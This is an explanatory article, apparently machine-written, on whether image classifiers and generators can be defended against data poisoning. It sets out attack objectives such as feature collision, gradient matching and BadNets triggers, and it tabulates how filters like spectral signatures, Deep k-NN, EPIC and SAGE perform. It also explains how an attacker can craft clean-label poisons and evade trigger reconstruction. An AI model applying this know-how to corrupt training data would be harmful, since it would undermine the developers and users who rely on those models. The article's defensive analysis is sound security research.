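# Whether image models can be defended against data poisoning

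## How training images are poisoned, and what a robust defence would have to do

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds, removes or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The technique is older than modern image recognition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known case to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Most of the later research deals with images. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, sorts about 45 attacks and more than 70 defences for computer vision alone.

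Researchers disagree about how well defences against data poisoning work. Some say that no robust defence is known, while others say that existing defences work well enough in practice. A third group accepts only defences with mathematical guarantees, and a fourth argues that a fully general defence cannot exist. Judging between these positions requires an understanding of how poisoning works.

### How an image classifier learns

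An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "fish". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the picture's pixel values through layers of simple arithmetic containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The network outputs a probability for each class, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest probability.

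Training sets the network's weights using pictures that the developer supplies with their correct labels. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's answer is from the label. The training procedure calculates the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. It then repeats this with the next batch of pictures, usually going through the whole collection many times. Afterwards the developer measures accuracy on pictures held back from training. None of these steps checks who supplied the pictures or why.

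Many poisons act on the output of a network's second-to-last layer. This output is a list of numbers (2,048 of them in InceptionV3, a widely used network) that can be treated as the coordinates of a point in "feature space". Images with similar content lie close together in this space, and the final layer divides it with a boundary, for example between dogs and fish.

Many developers train only that final layer. They download a pretrained network, freeze the layers that compute features, and fit a new boundary to their own pictures. This is a common form of fine-tuning, also known as transfer learning. Other developers train from scratch: all the weights start at random values, and the network learns its features from the developer's data. A poison that works against one method may fail against the other.

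### Pictures from unchecked sources

Networks improve with more data, and careful curation is expensive. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how training sets grew from thousands of hand-picked examples to billions of items gathered from the web, too many to inspect individually. LAION-5B, for instance, lists the web addresses and captions of five billion images, and anyone who wants to train on it downloads the images afresh.

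Some web domains expire between the day somebody compiles the list and the day somebody else downloads the pictures, and whoever buys an expired domain can serve any picture from the old address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined. The attacker could not have changed the captions, because they are part of the published list.

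They also reported that they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted their recommended integrity check, which compares each downloaded file with a digital fingerprint of the original. The check detects pictures that were swapped after a domain expired, but not pictures that were already poisoned when the list was compiled. An attacker can still put poisoned images online and wait for a collector's software to pick them up.

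### Three aims, and one neighbouring attack

Attackers poison data for three purposes. The crudest is to make the model worse at everything, which researchers call an availability or indiscriminate attack. Such an attack can do real damage, but Vassilev and colleagues note that a developer will usually detect it from the ordinary accuracy figures.

Targeted poisoning is meant to make the model misclassify one or a few chosen images while it works normally otherwise. One wrong answer among thousands barely changes average accuracy. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model err whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Ordinary testing misses backdoors too, because the test images do not contain the trigger. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, classes backdoors and other planted behaviours as integrity attacks, as distinct from attacks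 on availability. Most of the debate about defences concerns integrity attacks, because developers cannot detect them from accuracy figures.

All three differ from evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to the trained model instead of the training data, for example by adding faint noise to a photograph. In targeted poisoning, the attacker never alters the image that the model will misclassify, so the attack can work where the attacker cannot control the input, as with a face-recognition camera at a staffed security desk. A backdoor requires the attacker to both corrupt some training images and later place the trigger on the input.

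Whether an attack or a defence works depends on the threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, controls and wants. These assumptions include the poisoning budget, which is the number or share of training images that the attacker can add, remove or alter. In experiments the budget is often 1%, or 500 images on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The threat model also covers whether the attacker can change labels. If so, targeted poisoning is trivial, because the attacker can insert the target picture with the wrong label. Much of the research therefore studies the harder and more realistic case of clean-label poison, an image whose pixels have been changed so slightly that its label still looks correct to a person.

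### Feature collision

A correctly labelled picture can still teach a model something false, because small changes to many pixels, invisible to a person, can add up through the network's layers and move the picture far across feature space.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built an attack on this fact. Suppose the attacker wants one particular photograph of a fish, the target, to come out as "dog". The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base, and looks for a picture *p* that solves

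$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

Here *x* is a candidate picture, *t* is the fish, *b* is the dog, and *f* maps a picture to its position in feature space. The term containing *f* is small when the candidate is close to the fish in feature space. The term containing *b* is small when the candidate's pixels are close to those of the dog photograph, and β sets how much weight this term gets. The solution looks like a dog to a person but is close to the fish in feature space, which is why the method is called feature collision.

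A human labeller correctly marks the poison image "dog", but in feature space it lies deep among the fish. Training therefore shifts the decision boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The target fish lies right next to the poison, so it ends up on the dog side too, and training doesn't correct this because the target is not in the training set. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes the same effect with several poisons at once. Altered frog images surround a chosen airplane image in feature space, and when the boundary moves to enclose the frogs, it encloses the airplane too.

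Shafahi and colleagues tried this on InceptionV3 with frozen features, retraining the final layer on 900 dogs and 900 fish. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target and a single poison image. The retrained models misclassified every target, with a median confidence of 99.6%, while overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 points from 99.5%. The poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average.

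The set-up partly explains the perfect score, as they point out. The final layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training pictures (1,801), so it could fit every picture, including the poison. The attacker also knew the network that computed the features, and *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable under that "white-box" condition.

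When Shafahi and colleagues instead let all the layers train, the decision boundary hardly moved. The early layers changed so that the poison was grouped with its own class again and the target stayed in its correct class. To overcome this, they used 50 poisons made from different base pictures and blended a faint copy of the target, at up to 30% opacity, into each. With 50 poisons, about 60% of attacks made the model classify a bird as a dog, which is still a serious threat, though the method is much clumsier than using a single doctored photograph.

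### What gradient matching changed

A collision computed on one network does not last if training keeps rearranging the features. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, therefore stopped trying to place the poison next to the target and aimed at the training steps themselves. If the attacker could slip the mislabelled target into the training set, every step taken on it would push the weights towards the wrong answer. A label check would catch that. But other pictures, correctly labelled, can be altered so that together they push the weights in nearly the same direction. The measure to minimise is

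$$\mathcal{B} = 1-\frac{\langle g_{\text{target}},\, g_{\text{poison}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{target}}\|\;\|g_{\text{poison}}\|}$$

where *g*<sub>target</sub> is the gradient that the target picture would produce under the attacker's false label, and *g*<sub>poison</sub> is the summed gradient of the poisoned pictures under their own correct labels. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point the same way, so a small value of 𝓑 means close alignment. The attacker adjusts the poisons' pixels, within a tight limit per pixel, to bring 𝓑 down. A developer who then trains in the normal way lowers the loss on the poisons, and in doing so also lowers the loss that the attacker cares about.

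The attacker computes all this on a single clean, fully trained network. The victim's network starts from other weights and passes through many more during training. In practice much of the alignment still carries over, although nothing guarantees it. When Geiping and colleagues tracked the alignment in a network trained on poisoned data, it stayed positive throughout training.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1% and a standard 18-layer network trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attempts, while the feature-collision objective in the same framework succeeded in 1.25%. Gradient matching also worked on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, succeeding 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images altered and no pixel value changed by more than 8 steps on a scale of 256. Crafting the poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an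 estimated 500 days or more for MetaPoison, the earlier method that had worked on networks trained from scratch.

These rates are for attackers who know the victim's network design. On a common benchmark, poisons crafted for one design succeeded 45% of the time against that design and only 8% against a dissimilar one, although crafting them on several designs raised the 8% to 35%. Success also varies widely between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran gradient matching on 100 airplane pictures from CIFAR-10, aiming each at all nine wrong classes. The average success rate was 79%. Of the 900 combinations of picture and class, 59% succeeded in every trial, while 17% succeeded in fewer than four trials out of ten.

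### Why a check of the labels is not enough

Geiping and colleagues illustrate their threat model with a luggage scanner. An attacker wants the scanner to classify one particular bag as safe and can slightly alter a small part of the training images. A person reviews the whole training set, but the altered images pass inspection and receive their correct labels. The scanner then does well in testing but classifies the attacker's bag as safe.

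The reviewer in this story has done the job properly. A label check compares a picture with its label, and in a clean-label poison the two agree. The problem is how the picture relates, inside the network, to another picture that the reviewer has never seen. Looking more closely helps only where the attacker was careless. In the experiments of Shafahi and colleagues, the faint overlay of the target was often hard to recognise at 30% opacity and became noticeable at 50%.

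The best-known backdoor attack is far more conspicuous. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) took photographs of US traffic signs, pasted an image about the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) onto some of the stop signs, and relabelled those pictures "speed limit". The resulting networks classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean pictures ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained on unpoisoned data. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

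Anyone inspecting those training images could have noticed the sticker and the wrong label. Gu and colleagues assumed that nobody would inspect them, because in their threat model the victim pays an outside company to train the network, receives only the trained network and tests it on clean pictures. When the victim holds the data, a visible patch with a false label is a poor choice for an attacker, and later attacks in the literature have moved away from it. Vassilev and colleagues list triggers blended into the whole image, triggers disguised as natural reflections, and clean-label backdoors, which typically need more poisoned images but leave no wrong label to find.

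### Four tests for a defence

A defence is robust if it works against attacks it was not designed for, still works when the attacker knows about it, keeps the model accurate on ordinary images, and is practical to run at the size of real datasets. Meeting one or two of these conditions is fairly easy.

A defence first needs broad coverage, because the defender does not choose the attack. A method that looks for small fixed patches is no help against a trigger spread across the image, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that most backdoor defences for image classifiers were designed to counter fixed patterns. The defender does not choose the targets either. The uneven results of Xu and colleagues imply that a defence could lower an attack's average success rate and still leave the most vulnerable pictures exposed. It may also have to cover poisoned images aimed at text-to-image generators,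 as well as those aimed at classifiers.

A robust defence would also have to withstand an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the poison to get around it. The case for testing this comes from research on evasion, in which attackers alter a model's inputs rather than its training data. Vassilev and colleagues recount that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences by designing attacks against them, and that Carlini and Wagner had earlier bypassed ten detection methods. Those results settle nothing about poisoning, but they show that a defence that stopped the attacks available when it was published can still fail against attacks designed to defeat it. Real attackers may seldom know so much, and Cinà and colleagues concede that this white-box setting does not always represent practical cases, but they recommend it for evaluating defences as a worst case. A defence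 that fails this test may still stop many real attackers, but its users are then relying on attackers not knowing how it works.

Defences usually reduce clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Differential privacy, for example, adds noise during training so that no single image has much influence on the model, which weakens the effect of poisoned and clean images alike. When Geiping and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, pushing the attack's success below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, a loss few developers would accept.

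Other methods are sound in principle but take too much work to be practical. An early proposal for spam filters was to test each training example and discard it if including it reduced accuracy. Testing every image in ImageNet this way would take over a million tests, and web-scale collections are thousands of times larger. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, consider it impractical to inspect every sample thoroughly at such volumes. Some methods that examine the finished model also take a lot of computation. One of them, according to Vassilev and colleagues, requires training thousands of additional models for comparison.

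The evidence for a defence is either test results or a proof. An empirical defence is supported by having stopped the attacks it was tested on. Most defences are empirical, and the coverage and adaptive-attacker tests are hard for them to pass because they can only have been tried against a finite list of attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction. Some certified defences obtain the proof by training many models on separate portions of the data and letting them vote. Success is usually measured by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which it is proven that no attack within a given budget can change the prediction.

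Within its budget and threat model, such a proof covers even attacks nobody has invented yet, whether or not the attacker has read it. It does not cover attacks that exceed the budget, so the size of the budget matters as much as the existence of the proof. The ImageNet attack that succeeded 80% of the time used only 0.05% of the training images, but that is more than 500 pictures, so a guarantee against ten altered pictures would not apply to it.

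## The view that no robust defence is known

In October 2023 Vitaly Shmatikov, a Cornell University professor who studies the security of AI models, said, "We don't yet know of robust defenses against these attacks." He was quoted in MIT Technology Review's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*, which introduced Nightshade, a tool that alters artworks so that a text-to-image generator trained on them learns to draw the wrong thing, such as a cat when the user asks for a dog.

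Shmatikov, who did not work on Nightshade, was therefore talking about poisoning image generators, not classifiers. He added that nobody had yet seen poisoning attacks on modern machine-learning models "in the wild", although it "could be just a matter of time". Nightshade's developers had only recently submitted their paper for peer review, so other researchers had had little chance to look for a defence.

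Gautam Kamath of the University of Waterloo, another outsider, said in the same article that vulnerabilities "don't magically go away" in newer models and "only become more serious", because people place more trust in those models. Kamath did not say whether anyone could defend these models.

A month later Nightshade's lead author, Shawn Shan, was less categorical than Shmatikov. In The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023), he said that AI companies might find ways to detect and filter out the altered images, or to train models that resist them. He pointed out that filtering would partly suit the artists, since the companies would then not be training on their work. But he did not name a method that worked, and he said it was unclear what the companies were doing. Shan thought a defence might be possible, which is compatible with Shmatikov's view that nobody yet knew of a robust one.

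### Three claims that sound alike

The phrase "no robust defence" can mean that no defence stops every attack, that nobody knows of a defence against one particular attack, or that no defence works at all. These claims differ greatly in strength, and the last is the most sweeping.

The claim that no defence against data poisoning works is false. In tests by Geiping and colleagues, differential privacy greatly reduced the success of gradient matching, a poisoning attack, although it also made the model much less accurate. Shmatikov made the narrower claim that nobody knew of a robust defence against one kind of attack. That claim would stop being true once somebody published such a defence.

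The claim that no defence stops every attack could be true even if every published attack had a defence that stopped it. A developer could then run several defences together, but each one would add computing time, discard images or reduce accuracy, and the developer might still have no protection against an unpublished attack.

### NIST on attacks against AI in general

In January 2024, when NIST announced an earlier edition of its taxonomy, it said that developers had no "foolproof" way to protect AI systems from manipulation. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST computer scientist and co-author of the taxonomy, said that "there are theoretical problems with securing AI algorithms that simply haven't been solved yet" and that anyone who claimed otherwise was "selling snake oil".

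Vassilev was talking about much more than poisoned images. The taxonomy also covered evasion, privacy attacks, and "abuse" attacks, which plant false information in sources that an AI system reads. It applied to both chatbots and driverless cars.

Vassilev set a high standard when he said that the available defences "lack robust assurances that they fully mitigate the risks". A filter that stopped 95% of poisoning attacks would still fall short. His warning is a fair answer to a vendor who promises complete protection, but it does not help a developer judge how much protection a particular filter gives.

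One reason NIST gave, that training sets are far too large for people to monitor and filter, applies directly to images. Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, another co-author, said that an attacker may need to control only a few dozen training examples. Shafahi and colleagues used 50 to attack a network whose layers were all being trained. The number may be much higher for large image generators. Ben Zhao of the University of Chicago, who led the Nightshade team, told MIT Technology Review that attackers would need thousands of poisoned images to do real damage to the larger models, which learn from billions.

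### What NIST recommends against poisoning

In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues make a narrower judgement, calling targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". They also mention an impossibility result for a related attack on whole groups of similar inputs. But they recommend several measures that reduce some of the risk, and they list more for backdoors, on which they find a much larger literature.

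| Measure | What it does | Limit stated by Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Restrict who can change the training data | None |
| Provenance and integrity records | Show where data came from and whether anyone has changed it | None |
| Sanitisation and validation | Remove suspected poisons before training | Less effective against stealthy attacks; works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data |
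| Differential privacy | Limits the influence of any single image | May lower accuracy |
| Trigger reconstruction (backdoors) | Searches for a pattern that reliably makes the model err | Generally assumes a fixed pattern, so triggers that change with the image are a problem |
| Model inspection (backdoors) | Looks for signs of a backdoor in the finished model | Generally makes the same assumption; one version needs a great deal of computation |
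| Certified defences (backdoors) | Limit by proof what a given amount of poison can do | None |

The limit on sanitisation comes from a discussion of backdoors, but it matters just as much for targeted poisoning, where the attacker may alter only a tiny share of the images. However, poisons that are harder to detect tend to be less effective, so a filter may weaken an attack even if it misses some of them.

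Access controls and integrity records, such as the fingerprint checks on web-scale datasets, miss pictures poisoned before the developer collected them. Provenance records help with such pictures only if the developer has reason to distrust the source.

The evidence on filters is mixed. Vassilev and colleagues say that looking for outliers in feature space has been effective for convolutional networks, a common type of image network. They also cite experiments in which two well-known filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, failed against clean-label backdoors. Spectral signatures looks for statistical outliers, and activation clustering looks for poisons that form their own cluster. The experiments used malware classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about images. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that strong protection against backdoors needs more research, which does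 not imply that none of the known defences works.

### The legal duty in the European Union

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act makes protection against data poisoning a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to withstand outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change the systems' use, output or performance. Their technical safeguards must include, "where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" that try to manipulate the training data. The paragraph does not name a method or set a success rate, and a duty to respond to and resolve attacks makes sense only if some get through. The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, starts it on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed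 in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### Defences that nobody has tested hard enough

"No robust defence is known" can be true because researchers have broken the existing defences, or because they haven't tested them hard enough to find out whether they work. In *Machine Learning Security Against Data Poisoning: Are We There Yet?*, a shorter article by six of the researchers behind *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024) answer no, mainly for the second reason.

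Those who hold this view give two main reasons. First, most defences work against only one attack, with a few exceptions such as limiting the size of the gradient that any one training image can contribute. Second, few researchers have tested defences against adaptive attackers, so Cinà and colleagues describe knowledge of the defences' limits as "rather narrow".

Proponents of this view use Neural Cleanse, a defence that reconstructs triggers, as an example. Suppose a backdoored model classifies any dog with a yellow sticker as a parrot. The defender has the finished model and a small batch of clean pictures, and searches for a change that makes the model classify dogs as parrots. The search is likely to return something like the yellow sticker, whereas in a clean model it returns a scattered change, such as one that alters the colour of almost every pixel. An attacker who knows about this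 search can make the trigger harder to reconstruct by adding some correctly labelled pictures with the sticker to the training data.

Cinà and colleagues are just as critical of the attacks. They write that simple attacks have limited effect when the developer uses a suitable defence, and that stealthier ones require so much computation that they may be impractical for large models. Some published attacks assume that the attacker controls the entire training set. Their "no" therefore reflects the early stage of research on both attacks and defences, and they expressly accept that some defences work against some attacks.

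They seem to contradict Shmatikov on one point, saying that people already carry out poisoning in practice, and they give two examples. Users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay taught it offensive statements, and a group of extremists tagged pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search. Both cases relied on openly false or abusive material rather than the carefully altered images that make clean-label poisoning hard to detect, so they provide little evidence of whether anyone has used such images outside a laboratory.

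The 2025 NIST report also describes weak testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*, the field lacks reliable benchmarks for defences against poisoning and evasion, and evaluations are less rigorous because testing a defence against unforeseen attacks is difficult and slow. NIST's agreement with Cinà and colleagues is not fully independent, however, because Oprea co-authored both the NIST taxonomy and *Wild Patterns Reloaded*.

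### Judgements from 2025 and 2026

More recent publications repeat the concern, but only about particular attacks and types of defence. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes clean-label and feature-collision poisons as "among the most troublesome threats". These poisons get past both label checks and simple statistical filters. The survey still lists several defences against them. A developer can look for unusual patterns in the features, train the network to be less sensitive to tiny changes, or process the data to break the link between the poison and its target.

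*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes weaknesses in two kinds of existing filter. Filters that use no verified data tend to discard many clean images. The paper cites a study that tried five selection criteria on CIFAR-10. None isolated clean data precisely enough, and several did worse than random selection under at least one attack. Other filters compare the training data with a base set, a small collection of images that the defender has verified. In the same study, five such defences broke down when less than 1% of the base set was poisoned.

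But they also describe one existing filter, Deep k-NN, as a strong competitor against clean-label attacks, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that no defence works. Deep k-NN flags an image when its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space.

Their own filter, SAGE, uses a small set of verified images, both clean and poisoned. A network trained on a separate dataset computes features for every image. The filter then compares each unverified image with the verified ones, giving the most similar the greatest weight, and predicts whether it is clean or poisoned.

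On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisons in every test against three targeted attacks, including feature collision and gradient matching. After this filtering, at most 5% of the attacks succeeded, and SAGE discarded less than 2% of the training data. Without a defence, gradient matching with the same budget of 500 images succeeded in 90% of attempts in Geiping and colleagues' experiments. Han and colleagues also tested SAGE against four clean-label backdoor attacks. Only one competing defence achieved a significantly lower attack success rate, and it discarded so much data that the model's accuracy fell below 50%.

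If other researchers confirm these results, there will be a known effective defence against gradient matching on small pictures. The results depend on having confirmed poisons to start with, so somebody must already have caught part of the attack. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult, citing a test in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons of this kind. All seven attacks are also older than SAGE, so success against them does not show that it would withstand poisons designed to evade it. The experiments involved classifiers, so they do not test Shmatikov's remark about image generators.

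## The view that existing defences contain the threat in practice

Some researchers think that data poisoning is less dangerous in practice than in published experiments. They point out that existing defences stop many of the published attacks, often with little loss of accuracy. They also argue that the attacks are fragile, so one that works in those experiments may fail when the developer uses a different network, more data or another training procedure. If both points are right, a developer can manage without a perfect defence, because an attack would have to get past a fairly good one and still work with the developer's own training setup.

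### Looking for a second group inside a class

Two filters from 2018 exploit a side effect of backdoors. Suppose an attacker adds a brown pixel to some photographs of cars and labels them "cat". A network trained on the resulting dataset recognises the real cats by their appearance and the cars by the pixel. The "cat" class then contains two groups of images that the network identifies by different features, and a defender can look for the smaller group.

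Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, do this with a standard tool from statistics. The defender first trains a network on the whole suspect dataset and records each image's position in feature space, *R*(*x*<sub>i</sub>). For each class, the defender then subtracts the average position, written *R̂*, and finds the direction *v* in which the images are most spread out. Each image receives an outlier score:

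$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

Images far from the class average in that direction score highly. The defender deletes the highest-scoring images, removing 1.5 times the maximum number of poisons expected, and trains a new network on the rest.

The method relies on the poisons being far enough from the clean images to determine the direction of greatest spread. Tran and colleagues prove that this happens if

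$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where μ<sub>D</sub> and μ<sub>W</sub> are the average positions of the clean and poisoned images, σ² is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the squared distance between the averages must be at least 60 times σ². At 1% it must be at least 600 times σ². The guarantee therefore requires a small group of poisons to stand out much more than a large one.

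Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. Each added image carried a small mark, such as a single coloured pixel or an X. In their main results, the backdoor worked on 74% to 99.9% of marked test images before filtering and on 0% to 8.3% afterwards. In the 8.3% case, a network trained on clean data made the same mistake 8.0% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. The least successful filtering left 57 of the 250 poisoned images in the training set, which were too few to keep the backdoor working.

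The filter also discards many clean images, because the defender doesn't know which class is poisoned. A defender who expects 250 poisons deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) uses the same idea with a different statistic. It takes the outputs of the network's last hidden layer for each class, compresses them to a few dimensions and sorts them into two clusters with the k-means algorithm. The defender then treats the smaller cluster as suspect. But *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means produces two clusters whether or not the class contains poisons, so the defender has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. The overview adds that clean and poisoned images separate poorly when the trigger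 is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues did detect single-pixel triggers on the same dataset, so the choice of statistic may matter.

### When the labels are correct

Both filters have an easier task when the poisons are mislabelled, because a car differs from a cat in many ways besides the added pixel. Clean-label backdoors remove much of that difference. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 images, including 100 of its own clean-label poisons. The filter was given the poisoned class and allowed to flag 135 images. It found none of the poisons for most of the class pairs tested, and about half of them in the best case.

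In a more recent comparison by Han and colleagues, results varied greatly between clean-label backdoors. Each attack poisoned 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. In Narcissus, the attacker designs a trigger without seeing the victim's training data. The three "Wicked" attacks use existing triggers but choose carefully which images to poison.

| Defence | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG | Clean accuracy |
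|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Activation clustering | 4% | 89% | 94% | 94% | 90–95% |
| SPECTRE | 12% | 90% | 56% | 76% | 90–94% |
| Confusion Training | 10% | 81% | 57% | 76% | 91–95% |
| FLARE | 5% | 7% | 10% | 7% | 46–55% |
| SAGE | 13% | 27% | 46% | 34% | 93–95% |

The four middle columns give attack success rates. SPECTRE, like spectral signatures, ranks images by how far they deviate from the rest of their class. Confusion Training adds randomly mislabelled clean images to the training data. This stops the network from learning the clean images but not the poisons, which exposes the poisons. FLARE looks for clusters using every hidden layer of the network instead of only the last.

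Activation clustering nearly eliminated Narcissus but had no real effect on the Wicked attacks, so a developer who tested it only on Narcissus would have badly overestimated the protection. FLARE stopped all four attacks but left a classifier that was wrong about half the time. SAGE, Han and colleagues' filter, which compares images with a few verified examples, gave the best compromise, yet almost half of the Wicked-Blended attempts still succeeded. These results do not support the view that existing defences contain clean-label backdoors.

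### Filters against targeted poisoning

The evidence is better for targeted poisoning, which uses no trigger. Peri and colleagues designed the Deep k-NN filter for this case. It compares an image's label with those of its neighbours in feature space. A poison that looks like a frog and is labelled "frog", but lies among airplanes in feature space, has mostly "airplane" neighbours, so the filter removes it.

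EPIC, a 2022 method, filters images during training instead of before it and requires no verified images. It groups images by their gradients, the directions in which they push the network's weights. Images that push in an unusual direction end up isolated from the others, and EPIC drops them as training proceeds.

Han and colleagues tested both methods and several others under the same conditions, with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 and 20 attempts per attack. They ran feature collision, gradient matching and bullseye polytope, which surrounds the target with poisons in feature space. The victim retrained a pretrained network in the feature collision and bullseye polytope tests, and trained from scratch in the gradient matching tests. The table gives their results when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 steps on a scale of 256. The last three columns cover only gradient matching.

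| Defence | Feature collision | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching | Poisons removed | All images removed | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 100% | 95% | 0 | 0 | 94.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 0% | 10% | 39 | 225 | 90.1% |
| EPIC | 0% | 15% | 5% | 60 | 20,174 | 87.9% |
| Meta-Sift | 25% | 35% | 40% | 51 | 1,000 | 89.5% |
| Confusion Training | 5% | 70% | 15% | – | – | 90.5% |
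| SAGE | 0% | 0% | 5% | 480 | 897 | 89.9% |

Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean, and Han and colleagues used it to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked.

The strongest experimental support for the view comes from tests of gradient matching, which succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a defence, two with Deep k-NN, one with EPIC and one with SAGE. But 20 attempts is a small sample. An attack that works one time in ten would still fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time, so a result of 0% does not rule out some remaining risk.

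Deep k-NN removed only 39 of the 500 poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10%. EPIC discarded 40% of the training set and still missed 88% of the poisons, but the attack succeeded only once. One possible explanation is that a few poisons cause most of the attack's effect and these filters happen to remove them. *Not All Poisons Are Created Equal*, which introduced EPIC, builds on this idea.

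The networks trained after filtering may also have differed from the undefended ones in some other way. All the defended networks in the gradient-matching test were 4 to 7 points less accurate than the undefended network. Removing 225 images out of 50,000 should not lower accuracy by nearly five points. Han and colleagues do not explain the loss, and if something else about the training changed, it may also have weakened the attack. SAGE's result is easier to interpret because SAGE removed nearly all the poisons.

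Accuracy fell much less when the victim retrained a pretrained network. In all these settings, SAGE reduced it by at most about two points, and EPIC barely reduced it.

Results were less impressive on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 images in 200 classes. Bullseye polytope succeeded in only 30% of attempts even without a defence. SAGE found about half of the 250 poisons and lowered the success rate to 10% without reducing accuracy. Deep k-NN lowered it to 20% but reduced accuracy by almost six points. EPIC reduced accuracy by about as much and did not lower the success rate. With 20 attempts, the difference between 30% and 10% is only four successful attacks.

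### Making training less sensitive to poisons

Other defences try to make the poisons harmless without finding them. The simplest is strong data augmentation, which randomly changes the training images each time the network processes them. Developers already crop and flip images to improve accuracy. Stronger versions include mixup, which blends two images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. An attacker computes alterations for particular images, and blending or covering those images can disrupt the alterations. Augmentation requires no verified data and discards no images, so a developer loses little by trying it.

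In 2021, Geiping and several co-authors proposed a more elaborate method based on adversarial training, an existing defence against evasion. During training, the developer repeatedly creates poisons aimed at the current network and trains it to handle them correctly. The network gradually becomes less sensitive to that kind of alteration. The method takes a lot of computation because the developer has to generate new attacks throughout training, and it prepares the network mainly for attacks similar to the simulated ones.

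PureGen, published in 2024, cleans every image before training by passing it through a generative model, a network that has learned what natural images look like. The model adjusts the pixels in many small steps to make the image more typical of natural images, which tends to erase faint artificial patterns while keeping the visible content. PureGen therefore does not need to identify the poisoned images, but it also alters the clean ones and requires a suitable generative model.

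Developers can combine these methods with a filter, since they act at different stages. A poison that survives filtering must also survive purification or augmentation.

### Attacks that depend on the set-up

Feature collision shows how strongly an attack's success can depend on the experiment. When Shafahi and colleagues introduced it, a single poison made the network misclassify the target in all 1,099 trials. But when Han and colleagues gave the attacker 500 poisons and full knowledge of the pretrained network, feature collision succeeded in only 15% to 35% of attempts.

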